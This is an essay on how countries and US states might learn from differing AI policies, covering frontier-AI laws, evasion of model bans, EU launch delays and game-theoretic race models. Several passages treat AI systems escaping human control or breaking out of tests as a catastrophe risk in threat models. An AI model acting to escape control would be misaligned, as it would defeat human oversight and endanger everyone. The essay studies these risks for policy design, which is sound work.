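*Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf, 2002) found that states don't always experiment more than a national government would, although Justice Brandeis assumed they did. In its model, a national government must apply one policy everywhere, while each state can choose its own. The national government still innovates more if the states are alike or numerous, because it considers how much all of them would learn from an experiment, while each state hopes that another will go first. States may innovate more if there are several new policies to choose from, since a state learns more by trying something its neighbours haven't tried.

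Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, rejected the assumption that national governments can't vary their policies from place to place. They pointed to Britain, where a 2003 survey counted well over 100 local pilot schemes in five years, including payments for staying in school in 15 areas. The survey raised the concern that the government might run out of untouched test sites.

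In the model, politicians compete for votes in three districts over two periods. Suppose a successful policy gains a district 1 in each period, a failed one loses it 2 once, and the other districts can copy a success in full in the second period. A district acting on its own runs the trial if the chance of success is at least one in two. The three districts together benefit from a trial if the chance is at least one in three, because two others can copy a success. If the chance is between one in three and one in two, no district runs the trial, even though the three together would gain from it.

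In Cai and Treisman's model, a candidate for national office needs only two of three districts to win, so the candidate can promise those two the lessons of a risky trial in the third. Such trials occur in the model even when the chance of success is below one in three and the country as a whole would be better off without them. Cai and Treisman concluded that centralization usually leads to "too much" experimentation and decentralization to "too little".

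In *Laboratories of Democracy*, Cheng and Li (2019) reached a different result, that decentralization produces more learning only if the districts are sufficiently alike. In Strumpf's model, by contrast, the national government is the better innovator when districts are alike. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether Washington or the states would learn more about AI. The disagreement matters less between countries, because no world government can run trials in some countries for the benefit of the rest. Strumpf, Cai and Treisman, and Callander and Harstad all found that governments acting separately tend to run too few trials.

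### Trials that harm the neighbours

That conclusion assumes that any harm from a trial falls only on the district that runs it. Cai and Treisman dropped this assumption in an extension of their model, in which one district relaxes its pollution controls to attract investment and the smog spreads to the others. Independent districts run just as many of these trials no matter how bad the smog is, because each ignores the harm it does to the others.

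The same change to Callander and Harstad's model shows how it could work for AI. Let *h* be the expected harm that a trial does to each of two districts, and suppose the neighbour cannot copy what is learned from the trial. The district that runs the trial gains if *p* is greater than *k* + *h*, but the two together gain only if *p* is greater than *k* + 2*h*. If *p* = 0.5, *k* = 0.05 and *h* = 0.3, then *k* + *h* is 0.35, so the district gains 0.15 and goes ahead. But its neighbour loses 0.3, and *k* + 2*h* is 0.65, so the two together would reject the trial. If both run such trials and the harms add up, each ends up 0.15 worse off than if neither had.

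However, the same trial would be worth running if the neighbour could copy a success, because the pair would then gain 1 on average instead of 0.5, for the same total cost of 0.65.

Countries that act separately will tend to run too few safe trials whose lessons others can copy, and too many dangerous ones whose lessons stay private. Both problems arise in AI. A careful study of AI tutoring would help every education ministry, so each has a reason to wait for another to do it. A company that trains a more capable model gains know-how it will want to keep secret, while the danger may reach everyone.

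### What a trial needs in order to teach

Countries learn nothing from even a safe trial if they can't tell what caused the result. Wiseman and Owen argue in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* that a real policy experiment needs different policies, control over other influences, good data and repetition, and that American states rarely supply all of these. In their main example of success, the federal Department of Agriculture built research stations around the country after the dust storms of the early twentieth century to test ways of conserving soil. That work grew into a programme with hundreds of scientific papers on its results.

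Suppose one state bans companion chatbots for children under 16 and its neighbour doesn't. Over the next two years, hospital visits for self-harm fall from 100 to 90 per 100,000 teenagers in the first state, and from 100 to 94 in the second. Someone who looked only at the first state would credit the ban with ten fewer visits per 100,000, but comparing the two states suggests four. Even that figure is reliable only if the states were otherwise alike. If the chatbot company checked ages in both states, or children got round the ban, the comparison would make a useful rule look ineffective.

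AI also changes faster than researchers can usually study it. Two years after a rule takes effect, companies will probably have replaced the chatbot it was written for, and the results may not apply well to the new one. Results are also useful only if they come while somebody can still act on them. A trial of a speed limit easily meets that condition, but a trial of a system that might escape human control may not.

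### American state laws as experiments

The American states come closest to a laboratory for AI policy. Legislators there introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have attracted the most attention. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and send the state a summary of their risk assessments every three months, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with similar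 ones enacted in New York and Illinois.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers developments up to June 2026, compared nine bills, codes and proposals. Illinois requires developers to bring in outside evaluators, while California and New York only require them to disclose whether they have done so. California's law also protects whistleblowers, unlike New York's. But all nine texts share the same core, in which developers assess and reduce risks, and write and publish a safety plan.

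Policymakers are unlikely to learn much from these differences, because the same few companies fall under all three laws. Developers do not build a separate model for each state. If the Illinois rule leads a developer to find and fix a dangerous flaw, people in California and New York are safer too, so comparing the states would show no effect even if the rule worked perfectly.

The laws are also meant to prevent events that should be very rare, such as an attack that kills more than 50 people. Suppose a law halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 1% to 0.5%. Over ten years, a place without the law has a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and a place with it has a 95% chance. Most likely, neither has one, and nobody can tell whether the law worked. Incident reports might give an earlier signal, but a state that requires them will record more incidents than one that doesn't, even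 if its companies are more careful.

In September, about nine months after SB 53 took effect, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws that set up standards for independent audits of AI systems and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Audits may well be a good idea, but if Californian developers become safer, it will be hard to tell which law is responsible.

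CSIS described US states as laboratories and hoped that Congress would learn from them. So far, the states have mostly tested which provisions can become law. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that requirement. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to California's SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. These cases are useful evidence of what companies and politicians will accept, but not of whether a shutdown requirement or outside evaluation does any good, because the strictest versions never came into force.

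Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems would be a better experiment. It covers decisions such as hiring and lending, which happen every day and mostly affect the state's own residents, so researchers could compare Colorado with its neighbours. But the state passed the law in May 2024 and then delayed it until at least June 2026, and in March 2026 Curl and Rozenshtein wrote that its effect "remains to be seen". The effect would be hard to measure anyway, because researchers have proposed at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible, and a law could succeed by one and fail by another. Europe has also postponed its rules for such uses, so they can't provide a comparison yet.

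Nobody seems to have published data on whether any of these laws has made an AI system safer or a decision fairer. CSIS compared what the laws require, not what they have achieved. The lack of results doesn't prove that the laws are useless, and it is a poor reason to wait to regulate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. It notes that calls for better evidence had this effect in the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s.

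### Chatbots and classrooms

Rules on children's use of AI suit experiments much better than laws on frontier AI do. The effects of school and family rules on test scores, sleep and referrals to counsellors are common enough to measure within a year or two, and most of the harm from a bad rule stays in the place that adopts it. With thousands of schools, an education ministry could also choose by lot which ones allow AI for homework. Random choice would make the two groups as alike as possible in everything except the rule.

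Few governments introduce rules in a way that leaves a comparison group within their own borders. A state that requires age checks for chatbots normally applies them to every child on the same day, so it can be compared only with other states, which have different families, schools and health services. No state appears to have published an evaluation of a chatbot rule for children with a proper comparison group, and the same seems to be true of statewide rules on AI in schools. A trial of one tutoring program doesn't fill this gap, because it measures the effects of that program and not the effects of a government permitting or forbidding a whole category of such programs.

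Free-riding is also most likely with trials of AI rules in schools, because one government pays for a good trial and nearly every country could use the result. The British pilots show that a national government can run such trials when it wants to. Governments could also split the work, with each testing a different rule and all measuring the same outcomes.

### What a pausing country could show the others

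No government has paused frontier development, so there is no data on what a pause does. The closest case was the American export ban on two Anthropic models in June, which showed that a government can take a leading model off the market. It showed little about the effects of a pause because it lasted less than three weeks and customers could still use other companies' models.

If one country paused AI development for several years, others could see whether inspectors were able to find hidden training runs, whether researchers and companies left, and whether voters still accepted the pause once rival economies had newer systems. If the pause proved easy to enforce, other governments worried about AI would have one less reason not to pause.

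It would be harder to estimate the costs of a worldwide pause from one country's experience. The country might seem to lose little because it could still get medicines and software from countries that kept developing AI, and a worldwide pause would then cost more than its experience suggested. But if its companies moved abroad, it would lose jobs and taxes to other countries, and its losses would overstate the cost of a worldwide pause.

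A country that paused could not show whether more capable systems are safe, because it wouldn't have any. That evidence would have to come from the countries that proceeded, and much of it would be weak. In the example at the start of this section, people gave the cautious worldview a 60% chance of being right, and on that view proceeding carried a 20% risk of catastrophe. If one bloc proceeded and nothing went wrong, the chance that the cautious view is right would fall only to about 55%, because that outcome is certain under the permissive view and 80% likely under the cautious one. Proceeding would still have an expected loss of nearly half a unit, so a cautious bloc would have no reason to change course. A catastrophe would show that the cautious view was right, but too late to prevent the harm.

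The plan worth 3 units depended on getting a clear answer in the first period, and a few years without harm don't provide one. If the harm is global, a clear answer may also come too late for anyone to use. A pausing country would learn most from smaller failures abroad, such as a system that breaks out of a test and does limited damage, but it would hear about them only if foreign developers reported them. Even with good reporting, a system's good behavior is limited evidence about how a much more capable successor would behave.

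### Copying before the results are in

Governments may also fail to learn because they copy one another too early. In *The World Forager Elite* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson argued that one country's rules can hold back a technology because the dozens of other countries that could go their own way seldom do. Other countries copied American approaches to regulating aircraft and allocating radio frequencies. Many people expected China to defy the consensus against human cloning, but it didn't. In early 2020, public health authorities around the world dropped their established plans for epidemics and adopted lockdowns at nearly the same time.

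Hanson argued that a worldwide elite discusses each question and settles on a view, and that regulators follow it because they are blamed far more for a failure if they have departed from what others do. As a result, policies vary more over time than between places, and the world tries far fewer alternatives than it should. This makes it harder to learn from AI policy, because the technology is roughly the same in two countries in the same year but changes between, for example, 2024 and 2026.

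Regulators may also agree because they have found the best available rule, or because a visible accident has pushed them all in the same direction. Hanson answered the first explanation by arguing that many common policies look plainly wrong on inspection, and that in 2020 the authorities changed their minds together without strong new evidence. His answer depends on sharing his view of the policies. Some countries do choose different policies. In *Against Legal Harmonization*, Jeff Kaufman cites Portugal's decriminalization of drugs and the Netherlands' euthanasia law as examples that other countries now study, and argues that the trend towards common laws is destroying such chances to learn.

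AI policy partly fits Hanson's account. The European Union and the United States regulate AI very differently, and the Hoover Institution (2025) published an argument for keeping it that way. On this view, the United States regulates new technologies too little and too late, Europe regulates them too much and too soon, and the world may be best served if they keep taking different approaches. But the laws on frontier AI fit Hanson's account much better. CSIS traced their similarity to the people involved. The same companies, researchers and campaign groups advised legislators in several places, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio backed California's vetoed bill before helping to lead the drafting of Europe's code of practice. The ideas they share may be good, but they spread before anyone had tested them.

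American states have long copied laws without testing them. Strumpf recalls that ten states copied a 1931 California trade law word for word, including two serious typing errors. Gasser (2024), in *A Realist Perspective on AI Regulation*, accepted that varied rules raise costs for companies but called experimentation the right strategy, provided that regulators can learn from one another. Frontier AI regulators and their advisers already know each other well, but they have very few results to exchange.

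## Moving to looser rules and exporting stricter ones

Even when governments adopt different AI rules, companies and their customers can undo the difference. If one bloc bans a kind of AI system that its neighbour allows, people in the strict bloc may keep using it through a foreign server and still run the risk the ban was meant to prevent. This is a form of regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity, or its legal home, to escape a stricter rule. A developer may also find it cheaper to make one version of its product than two and build every copy to the strict bloc's standard, so people in the other bloc lose a product their own government allowed. This is rule export, often called the Brussels effect after the European Union's habit of regulating early and strictly.

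In the earlier example of two equal blocs, where each bloc's AI could harm only that bloc, a split left the world 5 units short of the best result whichever worldview was right. Suppose half the activity that the pausing bloc forbids goes on there anyway. The world then ends up 7.5 short if the cautious view is right and 2.5 short if the permissive view is right, so it has lost much of its protection against the more frightening mistake of being too permissive. If the pausing bloc's rule instead spreads abroad and stops half the activity in the other bloc, the two figures swap. Complete evasion or export would leave the world with a single policy that nobody had agreed on.

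### A game between governments and companies

Whether a national rule pushes companies to countries with looser rules, spreads abroad or affects only its own country depends partly on how companies expect governments to respond to evasion. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, two legal scholars and a computer scientist, describe this as a game. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies either comply or evade. If they evade, the government either enforces the rule more strictly, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that affects its citizens, or tolerates the evasion. Finally, companies can leave the market.

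Invented figures show how each side's move depends on what it expects the other to do next. A country's market is worth 10 to a company, and complying with the country's AI rule would cost the company 4. Evasion is free unless the government enforces the rule, in which case the company has to comply and pay a fine of 3. A company that expects enforcement complies at once, because it then keeps 6 rather than 3. One that expects no enforcement evades and keeps all 10. Suppose evasion does 6 units of harm to citizens. If enforcement costs the government 2, it will enforce, and the company knows it. If enforcement costs 8, perhaps because the company has no office or staff in the country, the company can safely evade. If compliance costs 12, which is more than the market is worth, and the government enforces, the company leaves.

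The game can end in four ways within one country. The government may leave AI unregulated. Companies may comply and adapt their products, which Lancieri and colleagues regard as the ideal case. Some companies may comply while others evade, so the rule protects citizens unevenly and penalises the companies that obey it. Or companies may withdraw, as Google did from China rather than accept censorship. The rule then stays in place, but citizens lose the product. That may suit a government that wanted a pause, but not one that wanted a safer version of the product.

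When many countries play at once, there are four possible worlds.

| Outcome | What happens | Do different stances survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Countries keep their own rules and put up with some evasion | Yes, with leaks |
| Harmonization | Governments agree on common rules or recognise one another's | Only where the agreement leaves room |
| Unilateral imposition | Companies follow one powerful market's strict rule everywhere | No, the looser stances disappear |
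| Fragmentation | Countries insist on their own regimes, and companies build separate products or leave | Yes, at a high price |

Multiple local regimes come closest to what defenders of jurisdictional pluralism want. Lancieri and colleagues think this outcome works well when compliance is cheap and companies gain little from scale. Frontier AI fits the second condition badly, because developers recover the huge cost of training a model by selling it worldwide. Fragmentation separates countries' stances most completely, but it slows the spread of useful technology, including the medicines and other benefits that a cautious country hoped to get from abroad.

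Lancieri (2025) argued in *AI regulation* that governments therefore face a trade-off between tolerating evasion, which allows regulatory arbitrage, and clamping down, which pushes the world towards fragmentation. Clubs of like-minded countries may harmonize their rules, though high stakes and conflicting interests make even that difficult. In their joint version, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold predicted that countries will insist on their own rules where it matters most to them, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate selectively elsewhere. They thought a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term. They most feared that companies would bring about harmonization by persuading governments everywhere to adopt loose rules.

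A company that already meets a strict rule in one market will sell the same version everywhere if a looser version would cost more to maintain than it would add in earnings. If the looser version would earn more than it costs, the company keeps both, and the permissive country gets the product it allowed. For example, after the EU required USB-C charging ports, Apple adopted them worldwide, presumably because making phones with two kinds of port would have complicated production. Software is often cheaper to vary, since a company can switch a feature off in one region. A trained model is harder to vary than an app built on top of it, so rules on training are more likely to spread than rules on use.

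### What can cross a border

A company can move its legal home fairly easily, but this often achieves little. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that the systemic-risk rules in Europe's AI Act apply to developers outside the EU that place a model on the European market. A company that moved its headquarters from Paris to Texas would still have to follow them to sell in France. The legal home matters more within the EU. The regulator in the country of a company's main European office usually leads enforcement of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and Lancieri and colleagues argue that technology companies have captured the Irish regulator and blocked enforcement.

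A pause would be easier to escape than a rule on sales, because it depends on where developers train their models. A developer could move its laboratory abroad and sell its models to its old customers. The pausing country could ban those sales too, but a developer with mostly foreign customers would still have reason to move.

A company can train a model abroad without moving, by renting computing time in a foreign data centre. Data centres are easy for inspectors to find at home because they are large, expensive and slow to build, but a government has no right to inspect one abroad. Only the few countries that make advanced chips, or the machines that produce them, can limit how much computing power other countries have.

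Staff can leave too, and a democracy has few acceptable ways to keep them, though it can restrict what people do while they are inside the country. The American export order of June 2026 barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States from using two of the company's models. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of American export controls against a specific frontier model. On 26 June the government let the company restore one model, but only to selected large companies and agencies, all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order had also cut off ordinary American customers, because a company that can't tell which customers a rule covers has to apply the strictest rule to all of them.

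Online access is harder to control when users are determined. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but people there sell accounts on shopping sites and through Telegram channels. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* also describes "transfer stations", businesses that buy access abroad and resell it to start-ups and other professional users in China. The trade continues even though Anthropic checks identities and tries to disrupt these networks.

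Russia shows how far a government may have to go to stop people reaching blocked sites. Many Russians reach them through virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a connection through another country. Russia banned advertisements for VPNs in mid-2025 and made their use an aggravating circumstance in some crimes. In 2026 it ordered mobile operators to disable a popular way of paying for them and forced Russian companies to limit access for customers who connect through one, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). VPN developers changed their software to make its traffic harder for the filters to recognise. A democracy that paused AI would probably not want to police its citizens' internet use this closely, so it would have to accept that some people would get round the pause.

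Downloadable models are the hardest to stop. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with enough hardware can then run the model without the developer's help. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, along with six smaller models derived from it. Moonshot, also Chinese, announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that DeepSeek's release shortened any advantage the United States could gain by withholding its models, because it gave several kinds of user a substitute. In an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos, CEPS put the gap between a frontier capability and its openly available equivalent at six months.

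Hardware still limits who can use these models. Small models derived from R1 run on modest equipment, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs a server. Even so, a country that bans a downloadable model can prosecute companies that use it openly but can do little about someone running it at home.

### Whether blocking a model keeps people from using it

Early evidence comes from Italy, whose data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train it. The block ended later that month after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper on the block, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days. That figure covers only developers who listed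 an employer or other organisation, and it measures their chance of publishing a finished version of their software on a given day, which averaged about 2.4%.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that paper, using a larger study and reaching a different result. Kreitmeir and Raschky followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared the change in Italy with the change in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before and after the block. They found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the block, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Experienced programmers closed slightly fewer reported problems. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest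 that ChatGPT's errors may have wasted more of beginners' time than its help saved, though they could not rule out that it was just a distraction.

Both papers found that Italians looked for ways round the block. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on an index from 0 to 100, and over the week they averaged 21 points higher. Use of Tor, a network that conceals where a user is, hardly changed through its ordinary entry points but rose by about 9% through its unlisted ones. These are signs of evasion, but they don't show how many people succeeded. The block was also mild, since Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude and GitHub's coding assistant stayed available, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of a lasting ban on all advanced systems.

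Longer restrictions don't seem to have worked much better among scientists. OpenAI did not allow access to ChatGPT from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, and China had its own restrictions. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (*Where there's a will there's a way*, 2024) trained a program to recognise abstracts that ChatGPT had polished, partly by its frequent use of words such as "delve". They applied it to preprints, which are papers posted before journal review. By August 2023, scientists had used ChatGPT on about 12.6% of preprints, and use was 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI prohibited it. The gap appeared before China's first major legal chatbot became widely available.

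Scientists in those countries may have needed more help with their English, so use might have been even higher without the restriction. Bao and colleagues tested this by comparing Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found more use where access was restricted. The restriction therefore probably had little effect, but the comparison can't rule out some effect. More than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, and scientists are better than most people at finding workarounds.

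Evidence from outside AI gives a better idea of how ordinary people behave. Since 2023, 25 American states have required adult websites to check visitors' ages, and some prominent sites responded by blocking visitors from those states. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, tracked individuals' browsing. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites, 50 were on sites that ignored the laws and stayed open. Of the 50 hours directly affected by the blocks, 40 continued (30 through VPNs and 10 on sites that ignored the laws) and 10 stopped.

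The same laws led some companies to evade them and others to withdraw, as in the game that Lancieri and colleagues describe. A ban on a frontier model might hold up better, because frontier models have far fewer close substitutes than pornographic websites do, though downloadable models keep adding to the number. How much leakage matters also depends on the harm. If a chatbot harms teenagers through daily use, a ban that stops a fifth of that use prevents about a fifth of the harm. If the danger comes from a few people planning a cyberattack, those people are the most likely to get round the ban.

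### Late launches in Europe

The best data on withdrawal come from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Its *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The EU got 11% of them later than the United States or not at all, and Britain 7%. Based on public sources, the paper tentatively identifies regulation as the main reason for 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases. Meta had the highest rate, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU and about 15% in Britain.

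The main obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. Britain kept broadly the same law when it left the EU, so the gap between 11% and 7% probably reflects the EU's tougher enforcement and slower guidance. Two jurisdictions can therefore regulate differently under nearly identical laws. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but its rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and enforcement began after the data ended. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, said policymakers should take such delays into account when designing AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

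The delays have mostly been short. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model, but developers in Europe could build on it from the first day. Delays also became rarer over time, and GovAI recorded none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. Launch dates can't show whether developers apply Europe's rules elsewhere, though, because a model released everywhere on the same day may have needed no changes for Europe, or its developer may have changed it for the whole world.

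Companies still withhold products from some markets. Apple launched its new assistant, Siri AI, in 2026 in Britain but not in China or on iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. The EU dispute concerns the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that obliges Apple to let rival products work with its own. Apple said that AI assistants need access to a great deal of private data, and asked for 18 months to build a safe way of giving rivals that access. The European Commission refused. In PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*, a Commission spokesman says the decision to withhold Siri AI "is Apple's and Apple's only". Europe accounts for nearly 27% of Apple's sales, yet the company neither opened the assistant to rivals worldwide nor gave up the product elsewhere. Both sides may still be bargaining,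 so Siri AI's absence from those EU devices could be temporary.

### Whether companies and data centres have moved

Late launches don't show that anyone has relocated, and neither does a survey by The App Association, a trade group. It found that nearly 60% of small European technology companies had experienced regulatory delays in developing products, compared with 44% of small American ones. A third of the European developers said they had removed or downgraded features to comply, according to Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*. The companies were describing their own difficulties to a group that lobbies for them, and because so many American companies also reported delays, many of the European delays would probably have happened without the EU's rules.

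The effect of AI rules on where companies locate is hard to isolate, because companies also choose places for their electricity, investors and skilled workers. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that taxes influence where investors and technology workers settle, and that land-use and environmental laws affect the cost of building data centres. The United States and China together have most of the world's AI computing power despite very different rules, so strictness can't be the main reason it is there. Economists face the same difficulty with carbon leakage, the movement of polluting industry to countries with weaker climate policies. They have to compare similar companies inside and outside the stricter policy, before and after it begins.

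Such a comparison would be premature for most laws on frontier AI. California's took effect only in January 2026, and a company that responded by building elsewhere would need years to finish a data centre. Present rules are also a poor guide to the effects of a pause. Publishing a safety plan takes some staff time, but a developer that had to stop training more capable models would lose its main business. Lancieri and colleagues thought that American deregulation might encourage companies to shift operations to the United States, and a real pause elsewhere would give them a much stronger reason to do so.

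### When one state's rule governs everyone

American lawyers are arguing about rule export between states. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, contends that the Constitution forbids a state to project its laws into other states, however good its intentions. In *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that some AI laws do this. Training is one long process, so developers can't train a separate model for each state. A state that changes how they train therefore changes the product for the whole country. The sponsor of New York's law on frontier AI developers said it would help protect people throughout the country and the world. Frazier replies that people outside New York had no say in electing its legislators.

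Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly told a congressional subcommittee that states stop working as laboratories when one or two large ones effectively set the rules for all (Thierer 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). He cited a 1997 paper on internet law by the legal scholar Dan Burk, who pointed out that a state that wants to try lighter regulation then can't. The Cato Institute calls this the "Sacramento Effect", after California's capital. Because California is such a large market, companies have more reason to tailor their products to its rules than to a smaller state's.

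Thierer wants Congress to override state laws on frontier models and on preventing bias during development. States would keep their general laws against harmful uses of AI and their role in areas such as policing, schools and elections. Frazier would rather let companies experiment with different ways of governing AI, partly through regulatory sandboxes. In these, companies launch products under relaxed rules and share information with the government. Frazier concedes that private governance tends to succeed only in competitive markets, which is a serious limit when few companies build frontier models.

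Defenders of state laws have a strong legal reply. Frazier accepts that the doctrine is unsettled, and in its most relevant recent decision, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a state law is invalid merely because it affects how businesses operate elsewhere. The Court upheld a Californian law that bans the sale of pork from pigs bred in very small pens, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs. A law on how developers train the models they sell in California looks much the same. The main difference is that a farmer can raise only some pigs to Californian standards, while a developer can't easily do this with a model.

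Supporters of strict state rules can also reply that loose rules impose a state's views on people who never voted for them, because a state that lets a developer take a catastrophic risk exposes people in other states to it. Brandeis wanted experiments that put nobody else at risk, and loose rules on frontier AI can fail that test as badly as strict ones. Whether California's strict rules or a neighbour's lack of rules is worse for other states depends on how dangerous the models are, which is what the states disagree about.

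Thierer's remedy of overriding the state laws would replace one state's dominant rule with a single federal one, so there would still be only one policy on frontier models. The federal rule would have more democratic authority, because everyone it binds can vote for Congress, but it would be no better as a hedge. Variety would survive mainly in laws on how AI is used, where companies can obey different rules in different places.

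A law can affect people in other places without limiting those places' policy choices. California's law requires developers to publish safety plans, and people in Texas can use that information without Texas changing its policy. But a law that required developers to remove a capability during training would remove it for Texans too. Congress or the Supreme Court can settle such a dispute between states but not between countries, so a permissive country that objects to a foreign rule has to either persuade the developer to build a second version or build its own model.

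## Racing: how one country's stance changes another's

Even if no company moved abroad and no country's rules spread beyond its borders, governments could still end a policy split by reacting to one another. The example of two equal blocs assumed that each bloc's policy was fixed. In practice, whether one bloc pauses or continues AI development affects what the other stands to gain by continuing or lose by pausing. A split works as a hedge only while both blocs keep their policies. If the cautious bloc abandons its pause for fear of falling behind, the world is left with one policy, which is the wrong one on the cautious view.

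Racing means cutting safety or speeding up because a rival might get there first. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave the first formal account of it for AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The winner's level of safety determines the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. More teams and more hostility between them make disaster more likely. So does better information about rivals, because a team that knows how close the others are has a clearer reason to cut safety. But in this model disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its worst enemy, and a government that fears human extinction would disagree.

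### A race between two countries

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which catastrophe can be much worse than defeat. Two countries compete to develop artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant tasks. Each country decides once whether to race or pause. A country that wins safely gets 1, while its rival gets nothing in a winner-takes-all race and something in a friendlier one. If the winner loses control of its system, both countries lose *C*. A *C* of 5 means a government thinks catastrophe is five times as bad as winning is good.

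A country that races accepts a 15% chance that its system will escape control if it wins. Roussel and colleagues based this figure on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. A country that "pauses" here still develops AI, but more slowly and with perfect safety, so it can still win.

A country's chance of winning depends on its lead and on σ, the uncertainty about the technology. If both countries race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−lead/σ)). If only one races, the effect is the same as adding 0.15 to its lead. When σ is 0.1 and the countries start level, racing while the rival pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

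If two countries start level in a winner-takes-all race and both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5 if winning is worth 1. A country that breaks the pause has an expected value of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), where a catastrophe is *C* times as bad as winning is good. That is less than 0.5 once *C* is above about 1.6, so a mutual pause holds if both governments put *C* above that level.

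Pausing is much harder to justify when the rival is already racing. If both countries race, each has a 42.5% chance of winning safely, and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. A country that pauses instead has an 18% chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 12.3%, because its racing rival usually wins. Pausing therefore lowers the country's chance of winning safely by 24 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by less than 3, which is worthwhile only if *C* is above about 8.9.

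Each country therefore has two thresholds, one for each choice its rival might make. When one country is ahead, the leader's thresholds differ from the follower's, so there are four in all.

| Lowest *C* at which a country pauses | Level start | Leader, 0.2 ahead | Follower, 0.2 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the rival pauses | 1.6 | Any *C* | 3.6 |
| If the rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues use these thresholds to define four worlds. If the countries start level, both race when *C* is below 1.6 (Preemption) and pause when it is above 8.9 (Safe Harmony). Between those values (Trust), each country does whatever it expects the other to do.

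The remaining world, Subversion, appears only when one country is ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races. Racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader still wins the other 62% of the time, so it has little to gain from taking risks. Only the follower's victory can bring catastrophe, so the risk is 5.7%, compared with 15% if both race.

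This split is stable and greatly reduces the danger, but it requires one country to have a clear lead. By the same formulas, no value of *C* produces a split when the lead is below about 0.13, so two evenly matched countries that fear catastrophe equally will either both pause or both race.

The thresholds also depend on the other assumptions. If a safe loser gets 0.3 instead of nothing, a mutual pause from a level start needs a *C* of only 0.8, and pausing against a racing rival needs 5.9. If the race remains winner-takes-all but σ doubles to 0.2, the figures are 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed gives a smaller advantage. A government that learns that the prize is smaller, or the winner harder to predict, may pause without becoming more afraid of AI.

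### Rivals who disagree about the danger

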